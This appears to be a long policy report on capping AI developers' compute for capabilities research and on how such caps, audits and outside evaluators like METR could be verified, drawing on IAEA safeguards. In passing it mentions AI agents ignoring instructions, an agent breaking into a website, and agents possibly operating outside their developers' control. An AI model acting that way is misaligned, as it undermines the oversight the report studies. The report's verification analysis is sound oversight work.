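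On these figures, a one-year delay is close to the maximum, which leaves little room for research to move outside the company. If developers now use only half their compute for capabilities research, the maximum falls to about ten months. But the fleet may not keep quadrupling. Epoch AI argues that within a few years the leading developers could have little left to gain from other companies' share of the world's chips, and that their growth would then slow unless the whole industry expanded much faster. If the fleet only doubled each year, the maximum would be about 25 months.

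*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. It treats the growth rate of that length as proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves growth in task length. If that is right, a single cut in compute followed by growth at the old rate causes a fixed delay, and only slower growth in compute has a lasting effect on the trend. The paper tested one prediction on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found the expected roughly linear relationship between the logarithms of compute and task length. That supports the link between compute and capability, but it is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion because these models came from before AI did much AI research.

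It may also be a mistake to rely so heavily on compute. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Separately, Parrack argues that developers working at full speed already lose time to accidents, such as the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a slower developer avoids such setbacks, pacing may slow it only slightly overall. Parrack offers this to reassure people who fear that the United States will fall behind, but it is bad news for someone who wants a year's delay, because the time saved by avoiding accidents would shorten the delay.

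The cap has some use despite these doubts, but a government that needs a full year to set up a lasting policy can't safely rely on "a year". It would be wise to ask for a lower cap, or one that tightens as fleets grow.

### Closing some of the routes

Specifying how the freed chips must be used can reduce displacement. Lifland and colleagues suggest that developers spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. Developers would have to publish the code and outputs of that safety research, with limited exceptions, so auditors wouldn't have to decide which projects concerned safety. At most 5% would remain for capabilities research. If Developer A's fleet quadrupled, 5% of it would be 200,000 chips, only slightly more than the 190,000 it would use under its own cap today. The government would also measure what the models can do and adjust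 the minimums, so a developer that found a way around the compute limits could face stricter ones.

The 70% minimum sends compute to customers who may use it for AI research, and publication might spread safety work that turns out to improve capabilities. Both are reasons to measure capabilities as well as compute.

Another approach is to let developers use only models above a certain age for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as this rule overall, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two. The cap slows research at once, while the age rule has more of its effect in the long term. Developer A's cap doesn't stop it from using its 190,000 chips to run ever better AI researchers, much as SALT I didn't stop either side from adding warheads.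 Requiring these AI researchers to be models at least nine months old, the figure Lifland and colleagues suggest, would slow this improvement.

A limit on risk itself would be the hardest to get round. Lifland and colleagues give the example of requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month. Such a limit would cover every route, including a larger fleet and research by customers. But outside assessors would have to estimate the risk, and Lifland and colleagues concede that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. Counting chips is much easier, so regulators will probably start there and extend the limits as developers find other routes, just as the naval powers extended theirs to cruisers in 1930.

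## How a limit on compute use can be checked

An inspector can count chips more easily than estimate risk, but a count is enough to check only the simplest limits. If a law capped the number of chips Developer A could own, an inspector could check compliance by counting them. If the law instead capped the compute it used for all research, the inspector would also have to know what the chips were used for. Developer A's actual promise covers only research that makes models more capable, so somebody also has to judge whether each project does that.

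*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an inspector's work into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of compute took place as described and followed the rules. The second is to confirm that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Lifland splits the audit of a compute disclosure in the same way. The first task tests whether the declaration is true (correctness) and the second tests whether anything is missing from it (completeness), a distinction nuclear inspectors also use.

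### What each kind of limit requires

Baker and colleagues write mostly about broad rules that would cover both building and using large AI systems. In an appendix, they work out which checks an inspector could skip if the rule were narrower. The narrower rule that is least demanding to check is a cap on the chips a party owns. The inspector asks for a declaration of ownership and then looks for large undeclared sites. Nobody has to see the owner's code or its customers' data, because the cap applies whatever the chips are used for. For the same reason, Developer A could use all its chips for capabilities research without breaking the cap. The cap would also miss rented chips, and some developers rent whole data centres.

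Minimums are also fairly easy to check. If a rule requires a developer to run certain work, the inspector only has to confirm that the work took place, and the developer has a strong incentive to produce the evidence. Lifland and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, that 70% of compute should serve outside customers. Because this minimum is a percentage, the inspector also has to know how many chips the developer has in total. Suppose Developer A shows that 700,000 of its 1,000,000 declared chips served customers. If it had another 50,000 undeclared chips, the true share would be about 67%.

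A maximum is harder to check than a minimum, because somebody has to establish that no further work happened anywhere. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector checking a restriction on AI development doesn't have to verify the details of customer use. The inspector only needs to verify how much compute went to development and how much to everything else, and then examine the development part closely. To separate the two, a cloud company could classify the work it hosts, or engineers could lock some chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training. Locked groups would suit a ban on training better than Developer A's cap, because capabilities research also includes running finished models as AI researchers, and the locked chips might still be able to do that.

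A limit is easiest to check when it is set at zero. Lifland and colleagues' simplest option is a temporary pause in which developers use all their compute to serve outside customers. Any training run would then be a breach, so an auditor would not need to measure shares of compute or distinguish one kind of research from another.

To check a waiting period such as Anthropic's 14 days, an auditor must know which model each job used. Lifland explains that the auditor would have to confirm that no internal job ran the new model, and to tell internal jobs from customers' jobs. The auditor would also have to watch for research that outside users passed back to the company. Anthropic's version also exempts safety work, and the blogger at Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself what counts. The blogger trusts software more than written rules, after a coding agent twice ignored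 an instruction in capital letters. Software could block a new model for 14 days, but if it exempted safety projects, people would still have to decide which projects qualified.

| Limit | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|
| A maximum number of chips owned | How many chips there are, including any at undeclared sites |
| At least 70% of compute for outside customers | The size of the fleet, and that this work took place |
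| A maximum share for all research and training | The size of the fleet, and what kind of work all of it did |
| No internal use of a new model for 14 days | What the whole fleet did, and which model each job used |
| At most 20% for capabilities research | What the whole fleet did, and whether each project improves capabilities |
| A 14-day wait that exempts safety work | What the whole fleet did, which model each job used, and whether each exempt project qualifies |

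All of these would be harder to check if they limited something other than compute. Baker and colleagues compare the inputs to AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they need. Advanced chips are easier to check because they are fairly specialised and typically sit in large data centres. Algorithms are just as specialised but take up almost no space. Staff are difficult to count because they divide their time and many other people can learn the work. For example, La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports Anthropic's claim that it moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. An outsider could confirm the transfers from personnel records, but would find it much harder to learn what those employees did afterwards.

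### A compute disclosure, step by step

Dean and Larsen describe how a developer would produce a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). The developer would begin by logging every job that its chips run. The log counts chip-hours, so a developer with 1,000,000 H100s has to account for 336 million chip-hours every two weeks. For a research job, the log lists the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the datasets. It also links the job to the AI agent that started it and to any jobs or agents that the job started, because one agent can launch many experiments. For customer use, the log lists the account, the model, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and whether any of the text is used in training.

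A count of every job has to include the failed ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises a recommendation by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, to count only the full training run and leave out repeated calculations and abandoned branches. The paper's argument is about measuring the compute used to develop a model, but it applies just as strongly to a cap on research, because a failed experiment uses compute and still teaches the developer something.

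Some customers choose a setting under which the developer keeps no record of their text. For them, Dean and Larsen would deliberately log the model and the number of tokens but no transcript, so an auditor could see how much compute they used but not whether they used it for AI research. The obstacle to storing more is privacy, not cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. To address privacy, they suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and hand them over on request, or that developers could store the data for only a few days.

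Next, Developer A converts its different chips into one unit, H100-equivalents. If the conversion is off by the same proportion for every chip, research's share of compute is still correct, but not if research runs mostly on one type. Suppose 95,000 chips of a newer type do all of its capabilities research, and Developer A counts each as two H100s. Research then uses 190,000 out of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, or 19%. If each chip really does the work of 2.5 H100s, research uses 237,500 out of 1,047,500, or about 23%. Honest engineers could disagree about the ratio, because how much faster a new chip is than an old one depends on the job. Dean and Larsen therefore want developers to publish the ratios they used.

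Developer A then takes the most difficult step, labeling its jobs as capabilities or non-capabilities work. An AI system does some of the sorting and people do the rest.

It also has to estimate how many chips were idle, including spares, chips that were out of service and new racks not yet in use. Developer A reports 70,000. If these count as part of the fleet, its research share is 19%. If they don't, the share is 190,000 out of 930,000, or 20.4%, and Developer A has broken its promise to stay below 20%. Idle chips can also make a developer look more restrained than it is. If Developer A received 200,000 more chips and hadn't switched them on, its reported share would fall to about 16% with no change in its research. Capping research's share of working chips would avoid this.

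Dean and Larsen suggest that the developer could publish the result every two weeks. The disclosure would include the allocation, the method, the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, an estimated error rate and a description of a random sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects. They would put the disclosure in the developer's SB 53 framework at first and later in a channel with real liability, such as its financial filings. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't lying. It would not stop executives who chose to lie, or reveal a scheme that the executives themselves didn't know about.

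A financial filing has already included something close to such a figure. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus split its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers. So a developer can work out how its compute is divided, and will publish the split when it has a strong enough reason. But this split is in dollars rather than chip-hours, and the research and development total doesn't separate capabilities from safety, as Developer A's auditor would need.

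In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure by checking that the jobs in the log are what Developer A claims and that no chips are missing from it. This requires extensive access to the company's code and staff. thezvi says outside evaluators get limited access partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. Developers would probably resist an auditor who wanted to read research code for the same reason.

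### Where safety research ends

An auditor can check a chip count against delivery records and electricity use. No such outside evidence shows whether a project counts as capabilities research, so classifying projects is the weakest point in the procedure. Lifland and colleagues give two reasons why a regulator would struggle to decide. The developer knows far more about the project than the regulator, and most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities. Suppose a team at Developer A studies why a model ignores some of its instructions. A model that follows instructions better is easier to control, but it is also a better product and a better research assistant. The team could truthfully describe its work as safety or capabilities research, and Developer A would prefer the description that kept it under the cap.

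The broad definition that Dean and Larsen use helps here because it classifies work by its effects rather than its purpose. The team's work would count even if every member cared only about safety, so the auditor doesn't have to work out anyone's motives. In the remaining unclear cases, Dean and Larsen don't think the exact definition matters much as long as nobody can use the exempt category to make large gains in capabilities. This standard is sensible, but an auditor may not know how a project affected capabilities until months after it ended.

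The strict line could also discourage safety research. Developer A reports 110,000 chips' worth of research with little effect on capabilities. If the auditor decided that half of it improved capabilities slightly, the capabilities share would rise from 19% to 24.5%. Developer A would then have to cut something to get back under 20%, and it might well cut a safety project rather than one that makes money.

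Developer A could avoid having to sort safety research from capabilities research by promising to keep the two together at or below 30% of its compute, their current total. An auditor would then only have to separate research from customer use. But Developer A could stop its safety research and use the full 30% for capabilities. A 20% cap on capabilities research is better, even with imperfect sorting, unless the sorting is wrong by more than ten percentage points.

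Lifland and colleagues prefer a rule that developers publish the research they do with their safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capabilities would then pay for all of the work but share the benefits with its competitors. They would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to something like 25% if the results looked good. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold particular details. However, a developer may keep its best models and methods out of research that it has to publish, which would make the research less useful. Lifland and colleagues also consider a version without publication, in which auditors would estimate how much the developer's main models could gain from the safety work.

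Even honest safety research will have some effect on capabilities. Lifland and colleagues assume in their modelling that using 25% of compute for safety research advances capabilities as much as using an extra 5% for capabilities research. If that one-fifth ratio held for Developer A, its 110,000 chips for safety research would add the equivalent of 22,000 chips to its capabilities research, bringing the effective share to about 21%.

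### What an audit of Developer A could establish

Suppose Developer A reports 19%, and the auditor has to consider how wrong that could be. If 6% of its declared compute is capabilities research under another label, the true share is 25%. If Developer A also has 50,000 H100-equivalents that it didn't declare, and uses them all for capabilities research, both the research and the fleet are larger than reported:

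(190,000 + 60,000 + 50,000) / (1,000,000 + 50,000) = 300,000 / 1,050,000 ≈ 29%

| | Capabilities research | Whole fleet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 640,000 | 1,000,000 | 64% |
| As reported | 190,000 | 1,000,000 | 19% |
| With 6% of declared compute misclassified | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 25% |
| With 50,000 undeclared chips as well | 300,000 | 1,050,000 | 29% |

At 29%, Developer A has broken its 20% cap, but it has cut its research compute by more than half, from 640,000 to 300,000. An auditor who could rule out anything above 29% could not certify that Developer A was under the cap, but could certify that it had made a large cut.

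To fake the cut entirely and do as much capabilities research as before, Developer A would need 390,000 undeclared H100-equivalents as well as the same 6% misclassified. That is more than the roughly 300,000 in the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 390,000 of them could need about 270 megawatts before cooling, compared with 35 megawatts for 50,000. An inspector therefore has a much better chance of detecting an entirely fake cut than a breach of a few percentage points.

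This depends on the 64% being right. If nobody audited Developer A before it made its promise, it could have overstated its starting point to make the cut look bigger. An auditor should therefore measure the share at least once before the cap takes effect.

The 6% in the example is Dean and Larsen's estimate for a method they have proposed, not a result from auditing a company. They argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a developer under pressure to slow down would have a strong reason to cheat. With additional measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

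The 6% figure measures the error left in the disclosure, and its importance depends on what it is a percentage of. The example takes 6% of all declared compute, which is 60,000 chips. If it meant 6% of the capabilities total, the error would be only 11,400 chips and the true share would be 20.1%, still just over the cap. It also matters whether the 6% covers undeclared chips, because if it does, the auditor could rule out the 29% case. A regulator who wanted to rely on the figure would have to settle both points in the audit rules.

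Developer A could allow for the error by aiming below the limit. If up to 6% of declared compute might be misclassified, it would have to report less than 14% for an auditor to conclude that its actual use was under 20%. If the auditor also couldn't rule out 50,000 hidden chips, the developer would have to report less than 10%. Better auditing therefore helps an honest developer a lot, because each percentage point of error the auditor removes lets the developer use another point of compute.

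The sample of 30 projects is one way to find misclassified work. Dean and Larsen would draw it in proportion to compute, so a project that used twice as much would be twice as likely to come up. If 6% of the compute in the sampled category is mislabelled, each draw has a 94% chance of missing it, and the chance that at least one of 30 draws finds it is:

1 − 0.94³⁰ ≈ 84%

The 6% applies to the sampled category, not the whole fleet. Developer A's non-capabilities research comes to 110,000 chips, so 6% of it is 6,600. If all 60,000 misclassified chips were in that category, they would make up more than half of it, and the sample would almost certainly include some. But the sample would miss them all if Developer A had listed them as customer use. The auditor should therefore sample every category, with more draws from the larger ones.

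Randomly selecting a project for review helps only if the reviewer recognises that it is mislabelled, which is hard for the same reasons that the line between categories is hard to draw.

| Share of the category mislabelled | 30 projects, all recognised | 30 projects, half recognised | 100 projects, all recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 63% |
| 6% | 84% | 60% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 96% | Almost 100% |

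If the reviewer recognises half of the mislabelled projects, two disclosures bring the chance of detection back up to 84%. With a new sample every two weeks, a persistent breach would very likely be detected within a few months. This holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent. A reviewer who is misled by a project's description in January will probably be misled by it again in February, so rotating reviewers would help.

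A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many projects are mislabelled. If the auditor finds nothing wrong in 30 projects, up to about 9.5% of the category could still be mislabelled, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To bring that below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 clean projects. If the auditor finds one mislabelled project out of 30, the true share could be anything from 0.1% to 17%.

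The auditor needs a way to follow up such a result. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses. An inspector could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious projects more closely, and then ask for more intrusive access than usual. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the developer switch off some of its chips during the investigation. The authorities could also impose a partial penalty for a suspicious result, so that a developer couldn't commit a large breach through many small, ambiguous ones. One doubtful project out of 30 would justify looking more closely at Developer A, and perhaps taking a larger sample next time, but it would hardly justify making the developer switch off chips.

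### Methods that exist and methods that need new hardware

Inspectors can use some of these checks today, while others depend on equipment that nobody has built or tested properly. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They think each layer could provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own, and that together the layers would cover one another's weaknesses. Their standard is meant for rival states determined to cheat, so it is higher than an auditor of a cooperative company would need. Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

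| Layer | How it helps | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a record of what it ran | Some versions are common, but they have unsolved security problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers could fit some to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
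| Sensors such as power meters | They help estimate how much computing took place | Engineers could fit them to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare employees' accounts with the declaration | Ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | In use for other purposes, but other parties can't easily check the findings |

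The three layers that rely on people are the ones Developer A's auditor could use immediately. Lifland and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify a minimum for customer use if the penalties for lying were harsh, though they would still prefer auditors inside the company. The chance that somebody reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 98% when 200 people know and about 33% when 20 know. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, so whistleblowers should be better at exposing a large secret research programme than a small one. Loyal employees are less likely to talk, and they influence one another, so the real chances could be lower.

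Power meters are also available, but for now they are better suited to checking a declared total than to distinguishing 19% from 20%. To estimate computing from electricity use, an inspector has to assume how efficiently the chips were running. Training commonly reaches about half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed. If an inspector assumed 40% and Developer A achieved 50%, Developer A would have done 25% more computing than the inspector estimated. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best efficiency a developer could achieve in practice, and helping honest developers reach it so that they don't appear to have computing they can't account for.

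Network taps could check individual jobs more directly, but a developer would worry about showing outsiders its trade secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a solution in which the taps record evidence of what the chips ran, but the developer keeps the recordings. The inspector receives only signed hashes, short codes calculated from the recordings. If the developer later altered a recording, it would no longer match its hash. The inspector can pick some of the recordings at random, and the developer has to enter them into a secure computer that releases only the information both sides agreed on in advance. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post about the same system, the two sides don't have to start by developing a chip that both trust.

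This system would show that a recording is authentic, which is a great improvement on a log the developer writes itself. The auditor would still have to decide whether the job improved capabilities, and the taps would cover only the chips they are attached to. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers improve them substantially. They call for pilot programmes in which people try to defeat the equipment before governments rely on it. Developer A could volunteer one of its data centres for a pilot while its auditor relied on logs, interviews and electricity records for the others.

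## What a verified limit leaves unknown

Suppose Developer A's auditor finds nothing wrong in the logs, interviews or electricity records, and certifies that capabilities research stayed below 20%. How much can the auditor claim? The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced a similar question for decades. It inspects states' nuclear material and reports its findings every year, and the conclusions it can draw depend on what each state has agreed to let it check.

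### From listed items to a whole state

The IAEA's early safeguards agreements covered only the items they listed, such as one reactor and its fuel. India and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the tests did not contradict the IAEA's finding that the listed items were in peaceful use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required more of states without nuclear weapons. Each has to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors count and weigh the material, compare the results with the state's records, and install seals and cameras to detect anyone moving it between visits. The IAEA could in principle also look for undeclared material, but its inspectors mostly went where states had declared something.

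Iraq had a comprehensive agreement. Inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much greater powers under a UN Security Council resolution discovered that Iraq's declaration, though largely correct, was badly incomplete. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for weapons by several methods, and had done some of this work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

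In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, which states can add to a comprehensive agreement. A state that adopts it must report on much more, including its uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuges and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours', and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. If both agreements are in force and the IAEA has found no sign of diverted or undeclared material, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It has done so for more than 70 states in recent years.

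| Agreement | What the IAEA can conclude for the year | A similar claim about Developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items only | The listed items stayed in peaceful use | The chips in one named data centre did the work in the log |
| Comprehensive agreement | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities | Less than 20% of declared compute went to capabilities research |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | All the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities | Less than 20% of all compute, declared or not, went to capabilities research |

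The auditor can make the last claim about Developer A only after looking for hidden chips and finding none. This does not prove that there are none, and the IAEA words its findings with the same caution.

Even the broader conclusion concerns only weapons. The IAEA had been drawing it for Japan for several years when three reactors at Fukushima melted down in March 2011. The accident did not make the conclusion wrong, because its cause, a tsunami that flooded the backup generators, had nothing to do with weapons. The Additional Protocol made the search for nuclear material more complete, but it did not add a check on how well a state runs its reactors.

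### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can learn about the past from physical traces. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Chips keep no comparable trace of past work. If nobody recorded a training run at the time, an auditor may have little to find apart from the finished model, which the developer can copy elsewhere and then delete.

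The IAEA also knows roughly how much missing material matters. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as approximately enough for one bomb, and plans its inspections around detecting a loss of that size. Nobody can set a lasting threshold for compute, because AI methods keep improving. If they improve about 3.5-fold a year, 50,000 hidden chips could do the work next year that 175,000 would do today. An auditor would therefore have to keep lowering the number of missing chips it treats as significant.

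IAEA inspectors know to search within a state's territory, while a developer can rent chips in any country from companies that have no agreement with its auditor. The inspectors also work under a treaty, member states pay for them, and the IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council. Developer A, by contrast, chooses its own auditor and could decline to renew the contract.

The comparison still holds on the main point, that a report can be correct about what somebody declared even if they also have a large secret programme. But it would be a mistake to expect AI auditors to reach the IAEA's level of confidence just by copying its rules.

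### What a passed audit does not show

The best result an audit could produce for Developer A is that under 20% of all its compute goes to capabilities research and there is no sign of hidden chips. Its models could still be dangerous, because it has 190,000 H100-equivalents for making them more capable and the audit does not test what the models can do or how well their safeguards work.

Developer A also runs classifiers on 110,000 chips to watch for misuse. The auditor can confirm that those chips were busy, but this doesn't show whether the classifiers caught anything. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice earlier, and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from existing types of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A compute log would not have helped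 find that gap.

The auditor can likewise count the chips Developer A gives to safety research, but somebody has to read the research to find out whether it is any good. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the argument did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other faults, it criticised a staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, neither of which more compute would have fixed.

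Incidents are even easier to miss, because the proposed audit samples projects in proportion to the compute they use, and an agent that breaks into a website may use hardly any. Suppose the agent's task is logged as its own project and uses 100 chip-hours, out of the 336 million that Developer A's fleet supplies in two weeks. If the auditor draws 30 projects from all of the fleet's work, it will pick this one about once in 112,000 audits. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a different kind of search from the proposed audit, by going through billions of agent runs.

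A pass is also weak evidence about compliance next year. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Developer A's auditor can certify only that the cap held during the period it checked.

These gaps don't make the audit a bad one, but it becomes misleading if Developer A advertises itself as "independently verified" without saying what the auditor verified. The auditor could prevent that by requiring the developer to quote the certified claim in full, with its dates, whenever it mentions the result.

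### Evaluators with wider access

Answering these other questions requires someone who can examine more than compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's plan for this. It appeared in October, a few weeks after Anthropic signed the White House Accord, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says it wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does, but it says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

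There are three tiers, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* describes them.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

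SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR's work is much wider. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

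Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Such rights were hard to get, as Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits even to METR. An evaluator auditing Developer A's cap on these terms would find it hard to tell, without customer data, whether customers were doing AI research and passing the results back. Without the architecture, the evaluator might also be unable to tell whether a project had made the models more capable. A developer that already gives embedded evaluators wide access may therefore still need to give a compute auditor further access, even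 though the compute audit is narrower.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he argues that big banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six people at a frontier developer will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would still prefer having the six people to having none.

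Experience at JPMorgan supports him, and suggests that having many examiners is not enough. When traders there lost more than $6 billion in 2012, US regulators had about 110 examiners in the bank, but none in the office that made the trades. Unlike METR, examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its behaviour. But examiners generally keep their findings confidential, while METR can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic. Anthropic still decides whether to act on METR's findings and whether METR stays.

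Anthropic's control over METR's access matters because parties often withdraw wider access first. Iran, for example, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 but kept its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors continued to check its declared uranium but no longer knew how many centrifuges it was making.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It is the best available test of what a wide check can deliver, although METR did not carry it out under the terms just described. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, saying that the project began well before the embedded-evaluator arrangement and was separate from it.

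The main difference was in redaction rights. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed information. The narrower redaction rights announced in October might have let METR publish more, depending on how Anthropic defined the categories.

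METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the project took roughly 28 person-weeks. They interviewed about 15 people and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

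METR's central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

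METR's access to unreleased models substantially affected this estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at the model Mythos, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change in the rate look more likely.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so an auditor who tracked only training compute could not have explained why the pace of progress had nearly doubled. METR's best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Developer A's cap also counts the chips that run AI researchers, but if better models got twice as much research out of the same 190,000 chips, the auditor would not detect the change.

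The wide check also tested Anthropic's candour. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators and judged that the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

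METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning. Only someone who had seen the private evidence could have made these comparisons.

METR did not establish how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, says that METR had planned to check this but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. If that is right, the widest outside assessment of a frontier developer so far left out the one figure that a cap like Developer A's would need.

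### What the redactions cost

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers know that METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year, but they cannot check its reasons.

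Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had got the trade-off right. METR believed the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal, given the stakes.

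McCandlish's safety argument is serious. If Anthropic has found methods that double the pace of research, publishing them could double it elsewhere. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason was behind any particular one. METR saw the evidence and could in principle have separated the dangerous details from the merely valuable ones, but Anthropic decided what to redact.

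What an assessment covers affects how much a company needs to hide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence that an agent might escape its controls does little to help a rival build a better model. METR's November assessment was probably close to the hardest case, because evidence about what makes research faster helps a rival a great deal.

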